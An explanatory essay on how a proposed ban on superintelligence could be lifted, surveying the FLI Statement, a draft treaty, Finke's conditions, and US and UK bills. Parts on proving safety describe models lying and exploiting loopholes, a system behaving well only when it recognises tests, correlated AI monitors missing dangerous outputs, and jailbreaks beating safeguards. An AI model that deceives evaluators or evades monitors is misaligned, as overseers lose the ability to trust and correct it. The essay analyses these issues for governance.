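# Judging whether alignment research has progressed enough to lift a ban on superintelligence

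## The proposed ban and its two conditions

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system, but several leading AI companies say they aim to. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, launched the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" two conditions are met. The first is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and the second is "strong public buy-in".

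A ban on those terms has no end date, but it could be lifted. Somebody would have to judge when to do so, based largely on the state of alignment research. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking.

### Who signed it

The launch was on 22 October, the date of Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The coalition was unusually wide. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, listed the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a papal adviser on AI, evangelical leaders, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. (The institute's website dates this launch announcement March 2026.) Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security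 adviser, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, both signed. According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, the organisers hoped that names such as Bannon's would appeal to Trump's movement.

The latest count on the Statement's own site, as of 26 July 2026, is 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Future of Life Institute has also published higher figures that conflict with this one. Its newsletter *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025) already claimed more than 120,000 the month after the launch, and a list of open letters on its website showed 134,015 in June 2026. The discrepancy matters little here because even the larger total measures support for the demand, and signatories have given no opinion on whether some future system is safe.

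### What the wording requires

The phrase "not lifted before" makes the two conditions necessary but not sufficient, so a government could keep the ban in place after both are met. Both must hold at once, so the ban would remain if either scientific agreement or public support were missing. The proposal does not cover the case in which scientists stop agreeing after the ban is lifted.

Scientists who agree that superintelligence *can* be built safely agree that a method exists. To agree that it *will* be built safely, they must also believe that developers will use the method. Suppose that researchers find a way to train a safe system at twice the usual cost. Scientists may then agree that superintelligence can be built safely but doubt that it will be, because a developer in a race could save half the money by leaving the method out. A consensus that it will be built safely therefore also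 depends on competition, security, law enforcement and the honesty of companies, none of which is a matter for alignment research alone.

People easily write "can" in place of "will". The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* misquoted the Statement at its launch as "can be developed safely and controllably". A few months later, the Future of Life Institute made the same change in its own *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), where the corresponding principle reads "can be done safely and controllably". It is unclear whether this was meant to lower the requirement, but anyone who wrote the condition into law would have to choose between the two verbs.

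"Safely" and "controllably" are separate requirements, so evidence that a system meets one does not show that it meets the other. A system could be safe without being controllable if it did no harm but would not let its operators correct it or switch it off. A controllable system could still be unsafe if it obeyed an operator who wanted to attack a power grid.

The Statement does not quantify "broad" or "strong." "Broad" could mean two thirds of the relevant scientists or 95% of them, and the Statement does not specify which scientists are relevant or whether they include employees of the companies that want to build the system. It is also not obvious which country's public must approve, since a superintelligence in one country would affect people in all the others. The institute published an American opinion poll with the Statement, but no rule for what poll result would be enough.

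The signatories seem to have different standards in mind. In the comments that Hardin collected, Russell described the demand as a proposal to require "adequate safety measures". Bengio's standard could be much harder to meet. He wanted scientists to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether by going wrong or through malicious use. Jon Wolfsthal, a former official of the US National Security Council, would hold the technology back until developers and their funders *know* that it cannot escape human control. The blogger thezvi wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he signed because the risk should be very low, though not zero, before superintelligence is built.

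The ban's scope depends on which definition of superintelligence is used. The Statement's preamble defines it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while the launch announcement requires only "most cognitive tasks". A system that beat every human at mathematics, programming and law but negotiated poorly might meet the second definition but not the first. Neither document names a certifier, meaning a person or body with the authority to declare that the conditions hold.

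Some of this vagueness is defensible, because the text's stated purpose was to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, and a slogan can do that without defining its terms. In an exchange that thezvi recounts, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defended the approach by arguing that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Dean Ball, a policy writer who had advised the Trump White House on AI, replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

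Tegmark's analogy works for the ban itself, because legislators can sharpen a vague prohibition. Miotti reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the sponsors of British and American bills have since taken up this task. The analogy works less well for the conditions, because the Statement's signatories need a test for when their ban may end, and nobody needed one for the ban on child labour.

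### The pause letter of 2023

Two and a half years earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) had called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The laboratories did not pause.

That letter called for a pause of at least six months, whereas the Statement sets conditions for lifting its ban. The letter did say that developers should not build powerful systems before there is confidence that the effects will be good and the risks "manageable", but it did not tie the length of the pause to that confidence. The six months could have passed without anyone becoming more confident.

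In other respects the older text was more specific. The signatories wanted confidence to be well justified and to rise with the size of a system's potential effects, so a system that could reshape the economy would need much more evidence than a chatbot. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". However, a footnote cites the OECD's AI principles as precedent, and these set a much lower standard, that systems must not pose "unreasonable safety risk". A new drug with known side effects may meet that standard without being safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

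The 2023 call for a pause did not make public acceptance a condition, although its signatories objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". The pause would also have stopped work already under way at several companies, while the Statement concerns a kind of system that does not yet exist. As thezvi reads it, the Statement forbids only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. He adds that many of its loudest critics expect no such system for years, so by their own forecasts a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect them for now.

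### Default ban and tripwire

The Statement proposes a default ban, which prohibits development until certain conditions are met and so puts the burden of proof on those who want to build. The opposite arrangement is a tripwire, where development is legal until a specified dangerous capability appears and must then stop or slow down.

Suppose a company wants to train a model with ten times the computing power of its last one, and nobody can say whether the new model will be able to do AI research without human help. Under a default ban, the company must show that the model will be safe before training can start. Under a tripwire, the company can go ahead until somebody, perhaps a regulator or the company's own testers, shows that the dangerous capability has arrived. The same uncertainty therefore counts against the company under a default ban and in its favour under a tripwire.

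The most detailed design for a default ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. By the researchers' figures, training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the proposed maximum and gpt-oss-120B about five times, though both models are already in use and neither is a superintelligence. The researchers set the limit this low because, they argue, nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and a limit set too high could do immense damage.

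They accept that the treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, and that bans are not usually the best way to deal with a dangerous technology. They make an exception for superintelligence because they think a mistake could be irreversible.

A petition of July 2026 comes closer to a tripwire. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the means of slowing AI development. Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* explains that they did not ask for a pause. Work would continue, but governments would be ready to slow it if AI began to improve itself faster than institutions could understand or control. The weakness of any such scheme is that the time between the alarm and the harm may be short. Capabilities might grow very fast if AI systems started to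 automate AI research, which is why the petitioners want the means of slowing it in place beforehand. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has since written that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that people could lose control of unconstrained self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

Ball said that he would have kept silent about a call never to build superintelligence, but that a default ban "until proven safe" troubled him because he could not see how existing research could proceed under it. This is a serious worry. If researchers can only learn how to make very capable systems safe by studying very capable systems, a ban that is too wide forbids the experiments needed to lift it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that he had imagined the clause as a concession to people like Ball. The writer thezvi doubts that anyone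 can ever *prove* a superintelligence safe, and thinks the realistic aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. That aim addresses the complaint about the word "proven", but leaves open which experiments the ban would allow.

### Why alignment is unsettled

An automated training process sets the hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical weights that determine how a modern AI system behaves, and nobody can reliably read a goal off those weights or put one in by hand. Developers therefore judge a system mostly by what it does, which works tolerably while people can check the results. Once a system produces proofs, programs or plans that no human can follow, its overseers may be unable to tell good work from work that only looks good, and training that rewards whatever they approve of may reward the wrong thing. Scher and colleagues point out that current models already lie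 to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' best efforts. Humanity can survive those failures, but Scher and colleagues argue that the harder problems are likely to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure, which would rule out the trial and error that made aircraft safer. They advocate a ban and say that they are offering intuitions, not a full defence. Their argument gives reasons to think that success is uncertain, though it does not establish that alignment will fail, and under a default ban that uncertainty is enough to keep the prohibition in force.

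### The questions that remain

A working version of the ban would need to specify whether developers must show that a method exists, that everyone will use it, that the risk is below some number, or that harm is impossible. It would also need to specify who judges the evidence, since the Statement has no certifier and the best-informed experts often work for the companies concerned. Finally, it would need to specify what form of evidence would let people who did not do the work, and who may not trust those who did, check it for themselves.

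The last question is how the requirement would affect the developers who have to meet it. A commenter on thezvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the cellphone, had ever met both conditions, and saw the Statement as an excuse to hold AI back more or less forever. If developers agree, they may see no point in paying for research that could never earn them permission to build. But if they think they can meet the conditions, the ban gives them a strong commercial reason to pay for that research.

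## What proposals and bills say about ending a ban

Researchers and legislators have drafted several treaties and bills to ban superintelligence, but few include a test for ending the ban. The most detailed draft treaty gives conditions for lifting the ban in its accompanying paper, but not in its articles. The American and British bills give no conditions for lifting their bans, though the American bill would also pause other advanced AI, and that pause does have an end.

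### Conditions about the state of research

In the paper presenting their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues write that the conditions for lifting its restrictions "may include" a years-long record of alignment researchers solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work, strong controls against misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project to carry out the development with due caution. Governments could add requirements on unemployment, concentration of power or international stability.

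This is stricter than the Statement's scientific condition in two ways. It requires a record, which takes time to build, so sudden agreement among researchers after one impressive result would not be enough. It also requires a global project, which helps with the difference between "can" and "will" because a single supervised project would have no competitors. The weaker wording of the Pro-Human AI Declaration would not require such a project. However, Scher and colleagues do not list public buy-in as a condition.

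The years-long record is hard to interpret because, under the treaty's limit on training runs, researchers would build most of it on models much weaker than a superintelligence. If the hardest problems appear only in stronger systems, ten years of good results with small models might be weak evidence. Researchers might get better evidence through exceptions, which the draft's technical body could authorise for activities such as safety evaluations, including training runs above the limit.

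Scher and colleagues expect the halt to be long, potentially decades, mainly because nobody knows how hard alignment is. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, or it might be too short. Governments can end a long halt early if alignment turns out to be easy, but they may find it difficult to extend a short one in time. Scher and colleagues add that even if researchers solved alignment quickly, governments would want years to deal with misuse, mass unemployment and concentration of power.

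One objection is that AI systems could do the alignment research themselves, in which case a few years might be enough. OpenAI's Superalignment team, since disbanded, had this aim, and Anthropic's alignment researchers pursue it too. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones are more dangerous if misaligned. The plan also needs systems that are already aligned, or that people can control well enough to get useful work from them. Scher and colleagues concede that the plan might work if developers became much more cautious. The estimate of decades therefore depends partly on the assumption that automated research is unlikely to work, so good evidence that it does work should shorten the estimate.

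Scher and colleagues also sketch six stages for reaching and using the agreement. In stage five, the world works on the problems blocking safe superintelligence, and in stage six it implements the solutions. The sketch includes no step between the two for checking that the solutions are right.

### Seven kinds of condition

Existing treaties offer little guidance on when to end a ban. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer, and finds none that specifies criteria for voiding the whole treaty. Their exit terms mainly cover a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal.

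Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China agree to a cap on training computation and raise it in steps, each time some condition holds. He proposes four tests for such a condition:

- **Accuracy:** the condition should hold only if the risks have really come down. Companies with money at stake will try to satisfy its wording, and opponents may try to keep the cap in place after development has become safe.
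- **Verifiability:** all parties should be able to tell, from evidence they trust, whether the condition holds.
- **Sovereignty:** governments should keep enough control over their own affairs to be willing to join and comply.
- **Precedent:** similar conditions should have worked in earlier treaties.

He considers accuracy the most important, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He then rates seven types of condition:

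| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lifting condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
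| Conditions specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These are one researcher's qualitative judgements, and another might rate some types differently. Only "progress in preparedness" gets a high rating for accuracy. Finke uses the term for safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, and the Statement's scientific consensus falls under it.

Finke's discussion of expert consensus shows why this type is difficult to use. Governments could appoint a council of experts and ask how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe over the next 25 years. But a government that cared more than the council about unemployment and less about rogue AI, or that was willing to take more risk, would hesitate to sign a treaty that let the council decide. Alternatively, governments could ask the council whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems, such as building AI with provable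 guarantees. Finke describes several candidates for the list but recommends none, and he does not think any one would be sufficient alone.

One possible condition for lifting a ban is that a capable model must withstand attempts to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes a 2025 test in which Zou and colleagues gave well-rewarded testers a total of 3,000 hours to attack a system. Many succeeded on some of the ten test cases, but none succeeded on all of them. In a later challenge open to anyone, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A government that had required only that no tester succeed on all ten would have relaxed the cap after the first test, while the system was still vulnerable.

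Conditions that are easier to verify have other problems. Governments can count AI-related incidents, but somebody who wanted to keep the cap could cause one deliberately. An absence of incidents with permitted models is also weak evidence that more powerful ones would be safe. If lifting the restrictions required a global AI project that included a certain country, that country could keep them in force by refusing to join.

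### Who decides when governments disagree

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted has no end date. All parties would meet every three years to review it, but only an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could amend it, and only by consensus. Other countries could recommend amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them. The treaty's technical body could propose a higher limit on training, which either the United States or China could veto.

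The two governments would therefore act as certifier, and the articles do not tie their decision to the four conditions. They could lift the ban without a scientific consensus, or keep it after one had formed. If researchers agreed in 2045 that their methods worked, China could still withhold its consent because it expected the United States to gain more from superintelligence. Scher and colleagues defend requiring both governments' consent because it protects the treaty from short-term pressure to relax it. The requirement does offer that protection, but it makes a justified relaxation equally hard.

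Finke instead recommends an agreement that would end after five years. A new organisation would use that time to propose lifting conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. If governments could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The idea comes from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties committed to research before specific measures, but Finke's restrictions would apply from the start. Starting with restrictions and setting the conditions later seems sensible when nobody yet knows what to measure, because researchers could first learn how the restrictions affect safety work.

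The deadline in Finke's plan changes who benefits from a deadlock. Under the treaty by Scher and colleagues, a Council member that wants to keep the ban only has to refuse consent. Under Finke's plan, a government that wants to build superintelligence can reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire. The burden of proof would then fall on those who want restrictions, so the plan would stop being a default ban after seven years at most. Finke acknowledges that developers who expect an agreement to lapse can also use the years before then to prepare to speed up. He suggests that a designated group of signatories could approve the conditions, which would make it harder for one country to block them.

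The two plans also differ on withdrawal. Finke would let a country leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. He intends this for cases where a country outside the agreement suddenly starts to catch up, and he would omit the clause if no such country had a realistic chance of doing so. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice and make the departing country give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. The remaining parties could still use force against that country if it tried to build superintelligence.

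A ban may also end because it stops working. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, ten years of progress would reduce it by a factor of about 59,000, and inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers. The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips. Even so, Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might one day have to compare the danger of a rival's secret project with the danger of building superintelligence themselves. If leaders chose to build it, the ban would end before the conditions for lifting it were met.

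### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI.

The permanent ban sets no condition for lifting it. Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Congress would have to pass another law to undo it. But Congress can repeal its own laws without anyone else's permission, so this ban might be easier to end than the "temporary" one in the draft treaty, which can't be ended without a rival government's consent. Neither supporters nor opponents of repeal would have to prove anything about alignment.

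The ban would also cover more than the Statement does. Sanders and Casar's official summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A system that equalled people at many tasks without surpassing them at any would qualify, and a court might decide that some existing models already do. The definition separately covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

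The pause on other advanced AI would last until a new federal regulator is running and has set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Landes puts the threshold at 10²⁵ training operations, ten times the limit in the draft treaty. After the pause, developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The regulator would be a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would have an expert advisory board, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

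This condition is institutional and does not require progress in alignment. The pause would end once the department wrote its rules, even if alignment researchers had learned nothing. If Congress never funded the department, the pause would continue even if researchers had solved the problem. Officials would make the scientific judgement later, when they reviewed individual models. The permanent ban would still apply then, and its broad definition might leave few systems above the threshold that developers could deploy.

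Sanders had used a similar device in March 2026. His bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would stop construction until Congress enacts legislation to safeguard the public from the dangers of AI. A draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the Statement on Superintelligence, with both its conditions, among the reasons for the moratorium. But Sanders made the moratorium depend on a new law rather than on scientific consensus or public buy-in. A Congress with the votes to pass that law could repeal the moratorium instead, so the condition is mainly a way for Sanders to state what he wants Congress to do first.

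The Los Angeles Times considered the September bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. According to Landes, the Senate and House versions (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) were still in committee after the November midterm elections, in which Democrats won both chambers. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

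### The British bill

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time.

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* contains many review clauses, but none for reviewing, suspending or repealing the ban itself. The Home Secretary would have to review the register of companies that supply computing power every 12 months, and the reasoning behind the compulsory safety precautions at least every six months. Emergency directions to developers would expire after six months unless the minister renewed them. The minister could add to the lists of dangerous skills and forbidden research aims, but would have no express power to remove those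 named in the bill. The government would also have to seek a worldwide ban, and the draft's list of terms for that agreement includes nothing about lifting it.

Progress in alignment would hardly help a developer under this draft. It defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get around the armed forces, police, intelligence services or government. A perfectly obedient system could have those capabilities too. A developer accused of intentionally working towards superintelligence could not defend itself by showing that it had followed a voluntary safety code. If the charge were recklessness, the court would disregard extra precautions meant to manage a superintelligence's risks rather than prevent its development.

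The draft also makes pursuing automated AI research and development a crime punishable by up to life imprisonment. This includes having AI systems choose evaluation methods or design reward mechanisms without human approval at each important stage. This prohibition would probably cover much automated alignment research. The draft has no exception for safety work, even if such research is the fastest way to make superintelligence safe.

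ControlAI may consider the lack of a lifting condition acceptable in a first step. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents the domestic ban as a way to start negotiations on an international agreement, and those negotiations could produce a lifting condition later. A future Parliament could also repeal the law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government has declined to support the bill but is exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Parliament scheduled the second reading, the first debate on the bill's principles, for 13 November 2026. It is unclear whether that debate took place.

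### Slowing development without a ban

Some AI executives favour slowing down if others do too. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing. In February, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. Finke adds that both men expressed doubt that an international agreement was feasible. Their condition for starting a slowdown includes no test for when it should end.

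A slowdown, such as a fixed cap on training computation, may not need a test of whether alignment research has progressed enough. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that each year the computation used for frontier models grows four- to fivefold and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as useful, so effective computation grows 12- to 15-fold. Under a fixed cap, only the algorithms would improve, so effective computation would grow about threefold a year, or less if algorithmic research needs large experiments. Capabilities would still grow, and governments could raise the cap a little whenever safety research had caught up.

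The advantage is that researchers would never have to certify superintelligence all at once, only show that the next, slightly stronger system was manageable, which they can test. The danger is that a long series of small, reasonable increases could lead to superintelligence without anyone having decided that it was safe to build.

Finke encourages companies to help with the intermediate steps. Many already set conditions that a model must meet before release, and he would like them to develop these into conditions sufficient for relaxing an international limit. He also thinks that governments could restrict particular capabilities, such as autonomous self-replication. Such a restriction would need no lifting condition because it would cover only what is dangerous. But nobody has defined these capabilities precisely enough to stop developers from getting around the definition.

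### Permanent bans and no bans

A permanent ban has advantages over one with a lifting condition. With so much money at stake, companies would press scientists and officials to declare any such condition met. Finke considers the absence of a condition easy to verify. A permanent ban could still be ended, because legislatures can repeal laws and, under the international law that Finke quotes, the parties to a treaty can end it at any time if they all consent. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the American bill in a personal capacity, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which is a much weaker claim than that superintelligence should never exist.

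Other supporters may not want superintelligence even if it is safe, and alignment research cannot settle that question for them. A permanent ban suits their view, but it leaves no agreed standard for repeal if political opinion changes. Legislators might end it because of a recession or a rumour about a foreign project, and the ban's defenders would have no written condition to hold them to.

Opponents of any ban can point to drawbacks that its supporters admit. Finke assumes that unrestricted AI would bring a large and lasting increase in economic growth. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American technological lead, exposing sensitive information to inspectors, and creating some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. Until the conditions for lifting the ban were met, governments would have to monitor every cluster more powerful than 16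 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and might have to attack data centres as a last resort.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Competition is therefore a serious objection to a national ban, but a weaker one to a treaty that includes China. The American and British bills direct their governments to seek international agreements, though the national bans would take effect without them.

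Scher and colleagues argue that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that governments accept nothing close to that risk from nuclear power. A treaty that requires decades of inspections will seem reasonable to someone who believes that figure and absurd to someone who puts the chance at one in a million. Better evidence about alignment could bring the two estimates closer, but most of the proposals and bills do not specify whom it would have to persuade.

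| Document | Lifting condition | Certifier | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | None named | None |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Four suggested in the paper, none in the articles | United States and China, by consensus | None; review every three years |
| Recommendation by Finke | A new organisation proposes the conditions | The parties agree the conditions; the organisation judges whether they hold | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
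| US bill by Sanders and Casar: superintelligence | None | Congress, by repeal | None |
| US bill by Sanders and Casar: other advanced AI | A working regulator with safety rules and model reviews | The new department, for individual models | None |
| U.S. Senate bill on data centres | A law that safeguards the public from AI | Congress | None |
| UK draft bill by ControlAI | None | Parliament, by repeal | None |
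| Slowdown that Hassabis and Amodei support | None; it begins only if others slow down too | None named | None |

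## Arguments about what proof of safety would require

Dean Ball argues that nobody could meet the Statement's scientific condition without first breaking the ban. In a debate with Max Tegmark that the podcaster Liron Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, he said that researchers can't learn whether superintelligence is safe by speculating, and have to build it, or at least big parts of it, and study it in a constrained setting. If the law forbids that, researchers could never get the evidence needed to lift the ban, and it becomes permanent. If the law exempts an approved group, that group gets a monopoly on the technology, which Ball thinks could also be dangerous.

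### Replies to the circularity objection

Tegmark replied that companies in other industries must already show regulators that a product is safe enough before selling it. Ball pointed out that aviation regulators ask manufacturers for positive statements about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of the turbine blades, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. Tegmark then said that a company that wants to build a nuclear reactor must first calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. Ball questioned what the equivalent safety statements would be for systems as general as advanced AI.

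Ball's point is strong at present. Engineers can calculate the risk of a meltdown because they know how often pumps and valves fail and how a reactor responds when they do. Nobody has comparable figures for the parts of a neural network. The reactor example shows that evidence of safety can come before construction, but only for a technology that people understand well.

A theory that holds at every scale would provide that understanding. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of civil engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. An engineer with a good theory of loads can judge a bridge longer than any yet built. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a rigorous theory of how neural networks generalise might likewise let researchers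 extrapolate from limited tests, though no such theory is complete.

Researchers can also study weaker systems, which a narrowly drafted ban would allow, and argue that the results will apply to stronger ones. Staged permission extends this idea. If governments raise a limit on training in small steps, as Finke envisages, each new system provides evidence about the next. This is the most direct answer to Ball because somebody eventually builds the system. But at every step the certifier must still approve a system stronger than any that researchers have tested, so staging reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it.

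Some of Ball's critics go further. thezvi recounts that one of them, Simeon, insisted that developers can prove safety before building. Whether they can depends on what counts as proof, and researchers use at least three different standards.

### Counting failures

The simplest standard is statistical. Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of situations and testers try *n* situations, chosen independently. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, they need enough trials that a system failing at rate *p* would pass them all only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* when *p* is small, *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore bound the failure rate at about 1%, and bounding it at one in a million takes about three million.

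A clean safety record is easy to overinterpret. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, from which they infer that the failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That inference holds with about 63% confidence, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of a clean run. Reaching 95% confidence would take three million miles without an intervention.

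Even a tiny failure rate may be too high for a system that acts often. If one failure could be irreversible, the certifier cares about the chance of *any* failure during the system's working life. To keep that chance below 1% over *N* actions, the failure rate *p* must be below about 0.01/*N*. By the same formula, showing this takes about 300*N* clean trials, or 300 for every action the system would ever take in use. If testers found a failure and the developer retrained the model to remove it, testers would strictly have to start counting again, because the retrained model is a new model.

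The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but a million rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to a million. It assumes, too, that the test situations resemble those in which the system will later be used. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them, in which case the mileage recorded earlier would no longer support the bound calculated from it. They expect this problem to be worse for powerful AI because its use will create unprecedented situations. Attackers also violate this assumption because they search for inputs that cause failures instead of drawing inputs at random. OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

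A system that recognises tests causes a more basic problem. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) models this with a signal that is correlated with testing, such as an unusual style of prompt. The system's actions may depend on the signal as well as on the conversation so far. An aligned system and one that behaves well only when the signal is present can then produce identical results in every test. No analysis of those results can separate the two, because they differ only outside the tests. This can happen even if the signal is unreliable and the system intends no deception. A model that has merely overfitted to the style of safety tests would look the same to the tester as a deceptive one.

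Suppose a system misbehaves only when it fails to recognise a test, and it recognises 99.9% of three million tests. Only the other 3,000 tests contain any information about how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking, so the bound on its rate of misbehaviour in that situation is one in 1,000 instead of one in a million. The certifier would not know this, because the test results do not show which tests the system recognised.

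Testing can still be useful if Santos-Grueiro's result holds. Tests can find particular failures, measure how well a system resists known attacks, and bound its behaviour within the tested conditions. A system that fails them is clearly not ready. The result is also conditional, so it matters less if researchers can make tests that a system cannot tell from real use, or can examine something other than its behaviour.

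Redundancy can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose two monitors each miss one dangerous output in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same output only once in a million, and testers need only about 3,000 clean trials of each monitor to support that claim. However, two AI monitors trained on similar data will probably miss many of the same outputs. If the second monitor misses a tenth of what the first one misses, the combined rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than if their misses were independent.

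### Proving that a system meets a specification

Some researchers want a mathematical proof instead. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that this is the only route to guaranteed control. Their central idea is proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it will meet a stated requirement when run. AI would first discover useful algorithms, then rewrite them as ordinary code with such a proof. Special hardware would run the code only if the proof was valid. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the finished programs will mostly not be neural networks, whose workings look too messy to verify.

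This is attractive because proofs can be very hard to find but easy to check. A superintelligence cannot prove a false theorem, so people could let an AI system they do not trust write the proof and then check it with a simple program they do trust. A certifier in Beijing could check a proof from a company in California without trusting the company. The hardware would also help with the difference between "can" and "will" in the Statement, since developers could not save money by skipping the safe method if the chips would not run anything else. However, that would require control over practically all powerful chips.

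Tegmark and Omohundro thought in 2023 that writing the code and finding the proofs were the hard steps, and that AI would soon be able to do both. AI has become much better at mathematics since then, which makes their optimism about proofs more reasonable. It is less clear that anyone knows what to prove. A formal requirement that nobody may access a computer without valid credentials is fairly easy to write. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that a requirement like "don't drive humanity extinct" is much harder, and suggest starting with the easier ones.

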